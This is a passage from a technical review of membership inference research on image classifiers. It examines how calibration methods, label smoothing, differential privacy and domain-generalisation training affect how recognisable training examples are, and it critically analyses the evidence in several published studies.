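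The fine-tuning and test images had the same rotation, so these figures reflect a mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning, not a change in inputs after training ends. The experiment also didn't include ordinary fine-tuning for comparison, so we can't tell from it how much of the drop is due to privacy.

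## Calibration methods and the recognisability of training data

Private training makes training examples hard to recognise but tends to leave the model overconfident. In *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2021) argue that the two generally go together, because overconfidence protects the training data and methods that correct it make the data easier to recognise. In *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue that attackers exploit overconfidence, so better calibration should make attacks harder. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Hintersdorf and colleagues measure overconfidence on unseen data, while Zhu and colleagues measure it on the training examples.

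### How overconfidence can hide members

Hintersdorf and colleagues tested three attacks that use only the probabilities a model outputs, without the true label. The maximum-score attack classifies an input as training data when the highest probability is above a threshold, and the entropy attack does so when the entropy is below a threshold. The top-three attack feeds the three highest probabilities to a small neural network. The attacker tunes each attack on a single shadow model.

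Suppose a model's highest probability is about 0.99 on its training images. If it is also about 0.99 on most unseen images, any threshold that catches the training images flags most of the unseen ones too. If it drops to about 0.6 on unseen images, a threshold of 0.8 separates the two groups. These attacks therefore work better on a model that becomes less confident on new inputs than on one that is confident about everything. But calibration requires a model to be less confident where it is less often right.

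For one common type of network, Hintersdorf and colleagues prove that almost any input can pass for a member. The units of a ReLU network output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions and applies a linear function plus a constant in each. Multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\delta$, and it eventually stays in one region. There the raw scores have the form

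$$z(\delta x) = \delta a + b$$

where the vectors $a$ and $b$ no longer change. For almost any input, the lead of the top score over the others then grows in proportion to $\delta$, and the highest probability approaches 1. With two labels and a lead of $0.5\,\delta$, the confidence is 0.62 at $\delta = 1$ and 0.993 at $\delta = 10$. Every attack that treats high enough confidence as a sign of membership will eventually answer "member".

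The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values have a maximum, so a heavily scaled photograph is no longer a valid image. The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on how networks treat images that someone might actually submit. The proof also covers only attacks that use a threshold, and the support for the top-three attack is experimental.

### False positives on unfamiliar images

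Hintersdorf and colleagues trained three networks, each on 12,500 CIFAR-10 photographs, and ran the attacks on non-members from several sources. The table shows the share of non-members that the maximum-score attack wrongly flagged as members.

| Non-members | Simple network | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.4% | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| Artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10 | 55.0% | 51.6% | 55.8% |
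| STL-10 (similar photographs) | 39.1% | 32.7% | 37.3% |
| Cat faces | 39.4% | 44.9% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.6% | 14.8% | 19.0% |
| House numbers | 13.1% | 6.3% | 20.8% |
| CIFAR-10 with shuffled pixels | 87.4% | 58.4% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-10 scaled by 255 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 91.0% |

The results for the scaled images match the theorem, even on EfficientNet-B0, which does not use ReLU units. The artificial images matter more in practice, because a generator can produce any number of them and about half are mistaken for training data.

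In Hintersdorf and colleagues' experiments, all three networks were confident about far fewer house numbers than unseen CIFAR-10 photographs, so they did react to the change in inputs. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that neural networks cannot recognise when they are working on unknown inputs. The networks' reaction also distorts the measured leakage if house numbers serve as the non-members. On the ResNet-18, the attack caught 92.3% of members, which gives an advantage of 0.48 against unseen CIFAR-10 photographs. Against house numbers the advantage would be 0.86, although the model and what it leaks are the same.

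A confident answer about a house number is always wrong, because none of CIFAR-10's labels fits. These results are therefore relevant to OOD detection but don't measure OOD accuracy. STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, so Hintersdorf and colleagues could have used it to measure accuracy and calibration under shift, but they report only how the attacks performed on it.

### Five versions of a dog-breed classifier

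The main evidence for the trade-off comes from Stanford Dogs, a collection of photographs of 120 breeds. Hintersdorf and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned it on 8,232 of the photographs and compared the result with four variants:

- **Label smoothing** sets the training target for the correct breed a little below 1.
- **A Laplace approximation** replaces the trained weights of the last layer with a normal distribution centred on them and averages the predictions over that distribution.
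- **Temperature scaling** here uses a temperature of 10.
- **L2 regularisation** adds a penalty on large weights during training.

| Version | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | ECE on test data | AUC, maximum score | AUC, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.5% | 59.7% | 0.251 | 0.781 | 0.783 |
| Label smoothing | 99.6% | 64.7% | 0.058 | 0.856 | 0.862 |
| Laplace approximation | 98.5% | 59.6% | 0.056 | 0.782 | 0.784 |
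| Temperature 10 | 98.5% | 59.7% | 0.510 | 0.698 | 0.796 |
| L2 regularisation | 74.1% | 48.2% | 0.119 | 0.618 | 0.619 |

Only label smoothing showed the claimed trade-off between calibration and privacy. The Laplace approximation calibrated the network just as well without changing how well the attacks worked. L2 regularisation improved both calibration and privacy, but it lowered test accuracy by 11.5 percentage points.

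The CIFAR-10 results are similar. Label smoothing cut the ResNet-18's ECE from 0.240 to 0.133 and raised the maximum-score attack's AUC from 0.775 to 0.871. The Laplace approximation cut ECE more, to 0.087, but lowered the AUC slightly, from 0.775 to 0.753. If better calibration itself made training data easier to recognise, the Laplace network should have had the higher AUC.

Hintersdorf and colleagues count the Laplace approximation as support for their view because it reduced false positives. On CIFAR-10, the maximum-score attack's false positive rate fell from 44.8% to 28.2% because the attack labelled fewer images as members overall. The share of members it correctly identified also fell, from 92.3% to 63.9%, so its advantage dropped from 0.48 to 0.36.

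The benefit of L2 regularisation is probably smaller than it looks, because the attacks do not use the true label. On CIFAR-10, the regularised network correctly classified 68.5% of training images and 58.0% of test images. Guessing "member" whenever the network classifies an image correctly would give an AUC of about 0.55, compared with 0.51 for the maximum-score attack. For the regularised dog classifier, the same rule would give an AUC of 0.63, slightly higher than any of the three attacks.

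These are single training runs with one shadow model each, so small differences between rows mean little. Stanford Dogs is also drawn from ImageNet, so the pretraining data may have included some of the "unseen" dogs. That could have made every version look harder to attack than it was. Neither problem is likely to explain the effect of label smoothing, which was large and appeared on both datasets.

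### Why label smoothing exposes members

With smoothing strength $\alpha$ and $K$ labels, the target for the correct label is

$$1 - \alpha + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

and the target for every other label is $\alpha / K$. In the dog experiment $\alpha$ was 0.1, so the targets were 0.901 for the right breed and 0.0008 for each of the other 119. A network that fits its training images closely learns to reproduce this pattern on all of them. It has no such training on unseen images, and its confidence on these varies much more.

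Hintersdorf and colleagues plotted the model's highest predicted probability for training images of dogs, unseen images of dogs, and images of cats. With standard training, all three distributions peaked close to 1 and overlapped heavily. With label smoothing, the distributions separated, and the distance between the training images and each of the other groups doubled.

The probabilities a model assigns to the wrong labels also reveal which examples it was trained on. *Membership-Doctor* (2022) reports that a network trained with label smoothing spreads these probabilities more evenly on members of the training set than on non-members. In its comparison of defences, label smoothing made the best attack more successful on almost all of the six datasets.

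Other work had already linked label smoothing to leakage. *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) reports that label smoothing improved both generalisation and attack performance. The dog classifier's generalisation gap also shrank, from 38.8 to 35.0 points, while the attacks improved. *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) reports that an attack's true positive rate on a dataset of Texas hospital records was 3.87% without smoothing and 5.61% with it.

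Label smoothing may also leak information about whole classes. In *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023) studied model inversion, in which an attacker generates images that represent a class, such as one person's face in a face-recognition system. Ordinary smoothing made these attacks more successful, while smoothing with a negative $\alpha$, which pushes the correct label's target above 1, made them less successful.

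The harm from label smoothing is thus well supported, at least for attacks of this kind. But this evidence is a poor basis for general claims about calibration, because label smoothing changes what the network learns about its training examples, and other calibration methods may not.

### What temperature scaling can and cannot hide

Temperature scaling gives an exact counterexample. Dividing the raw scores by $T$ turns the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ into

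$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}, \qquad \text{and raising to the power } T \text{ reverses it:} \qquad p_i = \frac{q_i^{T}}{\sum_j q_j^{T}}$$

At a temperature of 10, for example, the probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26. The model looks unsure, but anyone who sees all three numbers and knows the temperature can recover the originals. The best possible attack on the full output is therefore equally good at every temperature, including the one that calibrates the model best, so calibration can improve a great deal without revealing anything new about the training data.

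Changing the temperature may still help or hurt an attack that discards part of the output. In the dog experiment, a temperature of 10 made the network severely underconfident. It was right on 59.7% of test images, but its average confidence was only about 0.09. The maximum-score attack's AUC fell from 0.781 to 0.698, and the entropy attack's fell from 0.782 to 0.608. But the top-three attack, which keeps more of the output, reached 0.796, slightly above its result on the standard network, so the poor calibration had not protected the training images from being identified.

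In this test, Hintersdorf and colleagues used temperature scaling as a defence. They did not fit the temperature to improve calibration, which is how Guo and colleagues, among others, use it, so the row in the table is not evidence about that use.

### A model in which overconfidence helps attackers

Zhu and colleagues analyse the likelihood ratio attack and describe each example by three quantities:

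- **Data noise** is $1 - p^*$, where $p^*$ is the true probability of the example's label given its input. An unambiguous photograph has almost none, while a medical case that could equally be either of two diseases has a data noise of 0.5.
- **Limited data**, written $v$ here, measures how much the model's output would vary if someone trained it on a different sample. It shrinks as the training set grows.
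- **Relative calibration error** is the model's average excess confidence in the label when the example is in its training set:

$$\Delta = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[p] - p^*}{p^*}$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to the example's label. Zhu and colleagues assume that a model trained without the example gives its label a probability of $p^*$ on average, so the relative calibration error is also the relative difference in confidence between members and non-members. If $\Delta$ is zero, models trained with and without the example produce identical output distributions in this framework, and the attack can't work.

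They assume that the outputs follow Dirichlet distributions, a standard family of distributions over lists of probabilities. The probability of the true label then follows a simpler beta distribution:

$$p_{\text{out}} \sim \mathrm{Beta}\!\left(\frac{p^*}{v}, \frac{1 - p^*}{v}\right), \qquad p_{\text{in}} \sim \mathrm{Beta}\!\left(\frac{(1+\Delta)\,p^*}{v}, \frac{1 - (1+\Delta)\,p^*}{v}\right)$$

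The attacker's advantage depends on how far apart these distributions are. Zhu and colleagues bound it by

$$\mathrm{Adv} \le \sqrt{D(f_{\text{out}} \,\|\, f_{\text{in}}) + D(f_{\text{in}} \,\|\, f_{\text{out}})}$$

where $f_{\text{in}}$ and $f_{\text{out}}$ are the distributions of whatever the attacker sees, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

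In their main setting, $p^* = 0.5$, $v = 0.25$ and $\Delta = 0.2$, so the model's average confidence in the label is 0.5 when trained without the example and 0.6 when trained with it. For an attacker who sees only the probability of the true label, the bound on the advantage is 0.46, but the highest possible advantage is about 0.18. The bound is loose, and using the usual form of Pinsker's inequality, on which it rests, would halve it. If the outputs vary less from one training set to another, with $v = 0.05$, the highest possible advantage rises to about 0.35 for the same difference in confidence.

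The attacker may see one of three kinds of output. The full list of probabilities is the most useful, followed by the probability of the true label. A decision set, which lists every label whose probability is at least some threshold, is the least useful. A threshold near 0 puts every label in the set and a threshold near 1 leaves it empty, so the attacker learns little from either. In the simulations, the attack worked best at a threshold of 0.6. Adding randomness to the choice of labels weakened the attack.

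With all three kinds of output, the simulated advantage rose with relative calibration error and fell when data were noisier or more limited. The same held when the attacker had to keep the false positive rate at 0.1%. These simulations draw outputs from the assumed distributions, so they test the bounds rather than the behaviour of real networks. Zhu and colleagues checked the Dirichlet assumption on two image networks and found a close fit. However, they fitted the distribution to one model's outputs on many images, whereas the theory concerns many models' outputs on one image.

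The simulations also change one quantity at a time, which rarely happens in real training. A smaller training set makes the outputs more variable, which should hinder an attacker, but it usually also makes the network fit the members of that set more closely, which raises $\Delta$. The simulations therefore do not show that collecting less data protects the people in the dataset.

### Overconfidence on members and overconfidence everywhere

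Consider a network that is right on 99% of its training data and 70% of unseen data. Suppose that its confidence is the same for every training example, and the same for every unseen one. Three of the possibilities are:

| Confidence on members | Confidence on unseen data | ECE, training | ECE, unseen | Advantage from confidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
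| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |

Going from the top row to the middle row corrects the overconfidence on unseen data and makes the training examples recognisable. This is the change Hintersdorf and colleagues have in mind. Going from the middle row to the bottom row removes the extra confidence on training examples, which makes them hard to recognise again, as Zhu and colleagues predict. The framework of Zhu and colleagues does not cover the top row, because they assume that models are calibrated, on average, on examples outside the training set.

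A short proof shows how much of the conflict is unavoidable. Let $g$ be the generalisation gap in accuracy. A model's average confidence can differ from its accuracy by at most its ECE, so its average confidence on members exceeds that on unseen data by at least $g$ minus the two calibration errors. An attacker who answers "member" with probability equal to the model's confidence has an advantage equal to that difference. Some fixed threshold does at least as well, and therefore

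$$\mathrm{Adv} \ge g - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{fresh}}$$

A model with an accuracy gap of 0.29 between training and unseen data must either be miscalibrated on one of the two sets or report confidences that reveal membership. A model with no gap can be calibrated on both sets without revealing membership. The trade-off that Hintersdorf and colleagues describe therefore comes from the gap, and a developer who closes the gap by improving generalisation does not face it.

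Even with a gap, calibration may give little extra advantage to an attacker who knows the true labels, because such an attacker already has an advantage of $g$ from checking whether the model is right. However, the inequality gives only the minimum advantage. For the standard dog classifier, that minimum is at most 0.14, while the maximum-score attack achieved 0.45.

### Stronger attacks and defences that lower confidence

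Overconfidence on training and unseen data alike hides training examples from an attacker who applies one threshold to all examples. It gives much less protection against the likelihood ratio attack. In the standard CIFAR-10 networks of Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, that attack identified about a tenth of the training examples at a false positive rate where a single threshold did no better than chance.

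Training that narrows the difference in confidence between members and unseen images protects better against the attack. The same study's methods against overfitting included CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion. Like label smoothing, it trains the network towards softened labels. On CIFAR-10 these methods lowered confidence much more on members than on test images, and the attack identified far fewer members. So softened labels don't necessarily increase leakage. CutMix gives an image a different target each time, so it may not leave the uniform pattern that label smoothing does. But the networks were also trained with dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and a stronger weight penalty, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these methods.

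Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues propose the ratio of test loss to training loss as an easily computed warning sign, since it measures the contrast between the two sets, not the level of confidence on either. Across their experiments, the ratio tracked the attack's success only roughly. The attack identified 4.5% of the training records of their standard shopping classifier, which had a ratio of 1.70, but a smaller share for the CIFAR-10 networks trained against overfitting, which had a higher ratio of 1.88. Heavy dropout and a stronger weight penalty reduced the share identified for the shopping classifier to 0.8%, and its test accuracy fell from 94.9% to 93.2%.

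Some defences lower confidence directly. HAMP, the method proposed in *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing*, trains on labels much softer than those of label smoothing and penalises confident predictions. When someone queries the model, HAMP replaces the probabilities with random ones that keep the labels in the same order. This is meant to make the model behave similarly on training and test data, but the reported confidence no longer reflects how likely each answer is to be right.

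A model that hides its confidences can still reveal which examples it was trained on. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues altered each input slightly and checked whether the predicted label stayed the same, since labels tend to be more stable around training examples. This worked as well as attacks that use the confidences. Of the defences they tried, only differential privacy and strong L2 regularisation meaningfully reduced leakage. *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks* lists weight decay, which is nearly the same as L2 regularisation, among the ineffective methods. The strength of the penalty probably explains the disagreement, because the penalty that protected the dog classifier was strong enough to greatly reduce its accuracy.

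*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* describes a similar attack on HAMP. On CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the likelihood ratio attack identified 2.1% of HAMP's members, and a label-only attack identified almost three times as many. Protection was far weaker for mislabelled images planted in the training data to stand in for the most exposed examples. Attacks identified roughly 30% to 70% of these in models protected by HAMP, by RelaxLoss (which stops the training loss from falling below a set level), or by a method that trains the final model on synthetic images.

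Zhu and colleagues found that data noise hides members when $\Delta$ is held fixed. Mislabelled images may seem to contradict this, since a wrong label is as noisy as a label can be, but training on a wrong label can also make $\Delta$ large. If the true probability of "truck" for a photograph of people is 0.02, and a network trained on that label gives it 0.90, then $\Delta$ is 44. Lowering the network's confidence on all inputs leaves most of the contrast between these probabilities in place.

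DP-SGD was the best defence in this comparison, even with so little noise that its formal guarantee was worthless ($\epsilon$ above 3,000). It leaked about a tenth as much as HAMP on the most exposed examples and was slightly more accurate. DP-SGD limits how much any one example can change the model, so it reduces the difference between how the model treats training and unseen data, whereas HAMP's random probabilities only hide that difference.

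## Models trained to generalise across domains

The experiments so far tested whether models whose training examples are hard to recognise are also robust and calibrated. Two studies from Microsoft Research instead started with models designed to stay accurate under distribution shift and measured whether membership tests do worse on them. Domain generalisation means training a model on several domains, or sources of data such as hospitals, so that it does well on one it has never seen.

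### Why causal features might leak less

*Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (Tople, Sharma and Nori, 2020) represents the data as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The causal features are the direct causes of the label. For a model that predicts lung cancer, smoking is a causal feature and the make of a hospital's scanner is not. A causal model uses only the causal features, while an associational model uses anything that helps to predict the label in the training data, including the scanner's make if one hospital treats more cancer patients.

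Write $P$ for the training distribution, $P^*$ for the new one and $X_C$ for the causal features. Tople and colleagues assume that

$$P(Y \mid X_C) = P^*(Y \mid X_C)$$

so people with the same smoking habits have the same risk at every hospital. The best causal model for $P$ is then also the best one for $P^*$, whereas an associational model that relies on the scanner can fail when the scanners change.

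Tople and colleagues connect this with leakage by reusing Yeom and colleagues' loss-based attack, but with non-members drawn from $P^*$. The less a model's loss rises under shift, the smaller the attack's advantage. They prove that the attack's worst-case advantage against the causal model, over all shifts that satisfy the assumption, is no greater than against the associational model. They also prove that, for a suitable loss and a large enough training set, adding the same noise to both models' parameters gives the causal model at least as strong a differential privacy guarantee.

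These results compare worst cases, so an associational model can still do better on a particular shift. They also hold only if someone has identified and measured every causal feature, which is rarely possible for photographs or scans.

Tople and colleagues also state that the advantage against a causal model falls to zero as the training set grows, even with non-members from $P^*$. This claim seems to need another condition. Suppose a disease has one cause with two levels, and 99% of people at the high level have the disease, compared with 50% at the low level. Half of the training cases are at the high level, but everyone at a new hospital is at the low level. A perfect causal model has a confidence of 0.99 on half of its training cases and 0.5 on everyone at the new hospital. A test that flags any case with confidence above 0.9 as a training case has an advantage of 0.5, although the model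 has memorised nothing and is perfectly calibrated in both places.

### Simulated records and coloured digits

Tople and colleagues first used four datasets simulated from Bayesian networks, which specify how each variable's probabilities depend on its direct causes, so the causal features were known. The causal model used only those features, and a deep network used every variable. The attack was a small neural network that guessed from the target model's output probabilities whether an example had been in the training data. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Some of the examples outside the training data came from the training distribution, and others came from a shifted one, for which they changed the probabilities at random but kept the relation between the label and its causes.

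The task in the Child dataset is to predict an X-ray report. With non-members from the training distribution, the attack on the deep network was over 60% accurate when the dataset was small, but only 50% accurate beyond 10,000 records. With shifted non-members, its accuracy rose with the amount of data and reached about 80% at 50,000 records. More data should weaken memorisation, so the attack was evidently detecting the shift. Against the causal model, its accuracy with shifted non-members stayed below 60% and fell to 50% beyond 100,000 records.

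However, from about 10,000 records onwards, the causal model lost as much accuracy as the other model between the training data and the shifted data. The attack was near chance on one model and highly successful on the other, so its success didn't indicate how much accuracy a model would lose under this shift.

Treating non-causal features as causes raised attack accuracy. On the Sachs dataset, the true causal model had an attack accuracy of 50% and a prediction accuracy of 79%. Adding one non-causal feature changed these to 52% and 75%, and adding two changed them to 61% and 68.8%. The deep network had an attack accuracy of 76% and a prediction accuracy of 73%, so the model with two non-causal features was harder to attack but less accurate.

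The last experiment used coloured handwritten digits, labelled 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9. Colour matched the label for 90% of the images in one training domain and 80% in the other, but for only 10% of the test images. Tople and colleagues compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for a single classifier that is optimal in every training domain and so should rely on shape.

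| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87% | 16% | 66% |
| IRM | 70% | 69% | 53% |

The ordinary model clearly relied on colour. Even if it had memorised none of its training images, an attack that only checked whether the model was right would have an advantage of 0.87 − 0.16 = 0.71, or an accuracy of 85.5%.

### Rotated images, X-rays and six training methods

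IRM and similar methods have to find stable features, meaning features whose relation to the label is the same in every domain, without being told what they are. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *The Connection between Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Privacy of ML Models*, asked whether the methods that generalise best to new domains also leak least, and whether learning more stable features reduces leakage. They used handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, rotated by 15 to 75 degrees for training and by 0 and 90 degrees for testing, with 2,000 images per angle. They varied the number of training domains between two, three and five, and compared these methods:

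| Method | How it trains |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Pools all the domains |
| Random-Match | Gives random pairs of same-class images from different domains similar internal representations |
| MatchDG | Does the same, but learns which pairs share stable features |
| Perfect-Match | Does the same with known pairs, which are the same original image at different angles |
| IRM | Penalises a classifier that is not optimal in every training domain |
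| CSD | Separates the last layer's weights into shared and domain-specific parts and predicts with the shared part |

They used mean rank to measure how far a model had learned stable features. For each image, they ranked the images from other domains by how similar the model's internal representations of them were to its representation of that image, and recorded the rank of the rotated copy of the same original. A low mean rank means that the model represents an object in much the same way at any angle. For the membership test, they set a single threshold at the average loss of a sample of training images and classified any image with a lower loss as a member. The actual members came from the training angles and the non-members from the test angles.

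Methods with higher accuracy at the unseen angles generally had lower attack accuracy. Perfect-Match was the most accurate and the hardest to attack in every setting. But Random-Match was both more accurate at those angles than IRM and easier to attack. All the methods did about equally well on the training data, so differences in overfitting to the training angles can't explain this reversal. Attack accuracy did follow the mean rank, on both kinds of image and for any number of training domains. Mahajan and colleagues concluded that stable features, rather than OOD accuracy, predict privacy.

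Mahajan and colleagues trained each model to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays from two of three sources (NIH, CheXpert and RSNA) and tested it on the third. They shifted every training image without pneumonia downwards, which gave the models a false clue that was absent from the test data. Nobody knows the true pairs for real X-rays, so they replaced Perfect-Match with a hybrid that pairs each image with altered copies of itself and also uses MatchDG's learned pairs.

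Methods with a smaller gap between training and test accuracy were harder to attack when RSNA or NIH was the unseen source. When CheXpert was the unseen source, CSD had a larger gap than MatchDG but about the same attack accuracy. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that CSD had learned stable features, but they could not measure this on X-rays.

Models with similar accuracy on one unseen domain can rely on very different features. In a separate experiment on attribute inference, in which an attacker guesses a property of the input such as its colour, Mahajan and colleagues coloured about 70% of the rotated digits. They then tested the models on ordinary unseen angles and on images with randomly changed colours.

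| Method | Accuracy at unseen angles | Accuracy with random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 25.3% |
| Random-Match | 96.8% | 28.9% |
| IRM | 95.4% | 25.4% |
| CSD | 96.6% | 42.9% |
| MatchDG | 95.5% | 25.5% |
| Perfect-Match | 95.7% | 93.4% |

All six methods were between 95% and 97% accurate at the unseen angles, but only Perfect-Match did well on the new colours. High accuracy under one kind of shift is therefore weak evidence of accuracy under another, even for methods designed to ignore whatever changes between domains.

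### How a more robust model can be easier to attack

Mahajan and colleagues explain results like Random-Match's by noting that accuracy depends on whether the model ranks the right label first, while their attack depends on the size of the loss. Suppose two models do a yes-or-no task, and both give the right answer with a confidence of 0.95 on every training example, which is a loss of 0.051. The attacker flags any example with a loss of 0.051 or less.

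In the new domain, model A is still 95% confident in every prediction but right only 60% of the time. Model B is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. When B is right, its loss is 0.105, just above the threshold.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training data | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy in the new domain | 60% | 90% |
| ECE in the new domain | 0.35 | 0 |
| New-domain examples flagged as members | 60% | 0% |
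| Measured advantage | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Model B is more accurate in the new domain and perfectly calibrated there, yet the attack perfectly separates its training data from the new data. Model A looks more private because it classifies many new examples correctly with high confidence, just as it did in training.

Neither model need have memorised anything, because the change of domain alone could produce both advantages.

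### Adding differential privacy

Mahajan and colleagues also trained ordinary and Perfect-Match models with DP-SGD at $\epsilon$ between 1 and 10. On the digit images, Perfect-Match was about as hard to attack without privacy noise as with it at $\epsilon = 5$ or 10. The ordinary model was much easier to attack without noise than at any of the private settings. On the clothing images, adding noise at $\epsilon = 5$ also lowered attack accuracy less for Perfect-Match than for the ordinary model.

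At the same $\epsilon$, Perfect-Match was always more accurate than the ordinary model at the unseen angles, and much more accurate on clothing at the weaker privacy settings. So private training can still benefit from information about what should stay the same across domains. But the comparison favours Perfect-Match, because it uses known pairs that the ordinary model never receives.

The value of $\epsilon$ may also overstate the protection, because the guarantee covers one image and Perfect-Match needs the same original at several angles. If a digit appears at five angles, the $\epsilon$ for all five copies together can be five times as large.

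### Shift or membership?

The association between stable features and low attack accuracy is weaker evidence about memorisation than it seems, because the members and non-members came from different domains. A model has a low mean rank when it treats an image and its rotated copy alike, and the attack fails when the model has similar losses at familiar and unfamiliar angles. Insensitivity to rotation therefore lowers both mean rank and attack accuracy, so the two would tend to be correlated even if every model had memorised the same amount.

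Mahajan and colleagues used artificial "slab" data in which each point has two features. One has a simple but unreliable relation to the label, which is wrong for 0% and 10% of points in the two training domains and for 20% or 90% in the test domains. The other has a more complicated relation to the label that is equally reliable in every domain. To measure how much a model relied on this stable feature, they randomised the unreliable one and computed the AUC of the model's predictions. The more a model relied on the stable feature by this measure, the less accurate the attack was.

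The best result came from an "oracle" model that never learned from the unreliable feature. Only that feature's reliability changes between the domains, so for the oracle, the training and test domains are practically the same distribution. The attack can therefore detect only memorisation when used on the oracle, whereas it can also detect the shift when used on the other models. The oracle would probably still get the best result even if it memorised as much as they did.

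The oracle was also less accurate than the ordinary model in the test domain where the unreliable feature was wrong for 20% of points. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that OOD accuracy reveals stable features only under an extreme shift, and they recommend membership attacks as an additional way to choose models. Their attack may well be useful for that, but as a measure of sensitivity to shift rather than memorisation.

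A matched test would take its non-members from the training domains and report the effect of changing domain separately. The 400 further images that Mahajan and colleagues set aside from each training angle for validation would have been suitable non-members. The test should also compare each example with models trained with and without it, because a single threshold detects memorisation poorly. If Perfect-Match still leaked less than the other methods, that would be evidence that learning stable features reduces memorisation. In their 2026 evaluation of the likelihood ratio attack, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues left cross-domain data for future work.

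### A matched test with misleading backgrounds

The closest experiment is in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (Zhang, Pang and Mauw, 2025), which studies correlations that hold in the training data but mislead the model elsewhere. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A model that relies on the background will misclassify most waterbirds on land.

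Zhang, Pang and Mauw compared ordinary training with two methods that correct this. Group DRO minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on data with equal numbers from each group. They then ran the likelihood ratio attack with members and non-members from the same dataset and in the same group proportions. The table's right-hand columns give the share of members that the attack identified in a rare group, at a false positive rate of about 3% for Waterbirds and 0.1% for the other datasets.

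| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy: ordinary | DRO | DFR | Members caught: ordinary | DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 34.3% | 78.1% | 77.7% | 30.9% | 31.1% | 33.2% |
| CelebA | 42.7% | 86.1% | 84.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| MultiNLI | 61.8% | 73.0% | 71.3% | 8.3% | 9.1% | 7.8% |
| CivilComments | 53.3% | 68.6% | 69.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Worst-group accuracy is OOD accuracy on a test set containing only the worst-performing group. It more than doubled on Waterbirds and roughly doubled on CelebA, while leakage hardly changed. The AUC over all Waterbirds images was 0.554 for ordinary training, 0.552 for DRO and 0.554 for DFR. On this evidence, a model can become much more robust to a change in the mix of groups without its training examples becoming harder to recognise.

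Zhang, Pang and Mauw attribute this to memorisation. Networks trained with DFR had nearly the same memorisation scores as ordinary ones, and DRO gave higher scores for the rare groups. The internal representations of DRO networks resembled those of ordinary networks almost as closely as ordinary networks' representations resemble each other. DRO and DFR seem to change how a network uses its features more than which features it learns. Once a network has memorised the few exceptions to a spurious rule, learning a better rule would do little to reduce its training error.

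The experiment didn't include IRM or the matching methods, so it doesn't refute Mahajan and colleagues' claim about stable features. It also used shadow models from ordinary training to attack all three kinds of network, which may have understated the leakage from DRO and DFR. The Waterbirds figures are rough because each model trained on about 28 of the waterbirds on land, and a 3% false positive rate in a group of that size is roughly one bird.

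### Calibration in every training domain

None of these studies measured calibration, but calibration has its own connection to stable features. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, call a classifier calibrated across domains if, for every training domain $e$ and every output $\alpha$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid f(X) = \alpha,\ E = e\,] = \alpha$$

Calibration within each domain is a stricter requirement than calibration on the pooled data. If a model gives patients at two hospitals a 90% risk of illness, and 85% of them are ill at one hospital and 95% at the other, the errors can cancel in the pooled data. The difference suggests that the model relies on a feature whose relationship to illness varies between hospitals.

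The coloured digits give a worked example. Suppose shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time everywhere, while colour does so 90% and 80% of the time in two equally large training domains and 10% of the time in the new one. Compare a model that uses only colour with one that uses only shape, each with a constant confidence equal to its pooled training accuracy:

| | Colour only | Shape only |
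|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| ECE on pooled training domains | 0 | 0 |
| ECE within each training domain | 0.05 | 0 |
| Accuracy in the new domain | 10% | 75% |
| ECE in the new domain | 0.75 | 0 |

With unlimited training data, both models behave the same on training examples as on fresh ones from the same domains. On pooled data from those domains, the colour model is calibrated and more accurate than the shape model, but it fails completely in the new domain. The only warning of this failure is the colour model's small calibration errors within the individual training domains.

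Wald and colleagues prove that a model calibrated in every training domain is invariant, meaning that a given output implies the same probability of "yes" in each domain. Conversely, a single correction to an invariant model's outputs can calibrate it in all these domains. Their idea of a stable feature is broader than Tople and colleagues' idea of a causal feature. For example, signs of infection on an X-ray are effects of a disease, not causes, but they count as stable if the disease produces them in the same way at every hospital.

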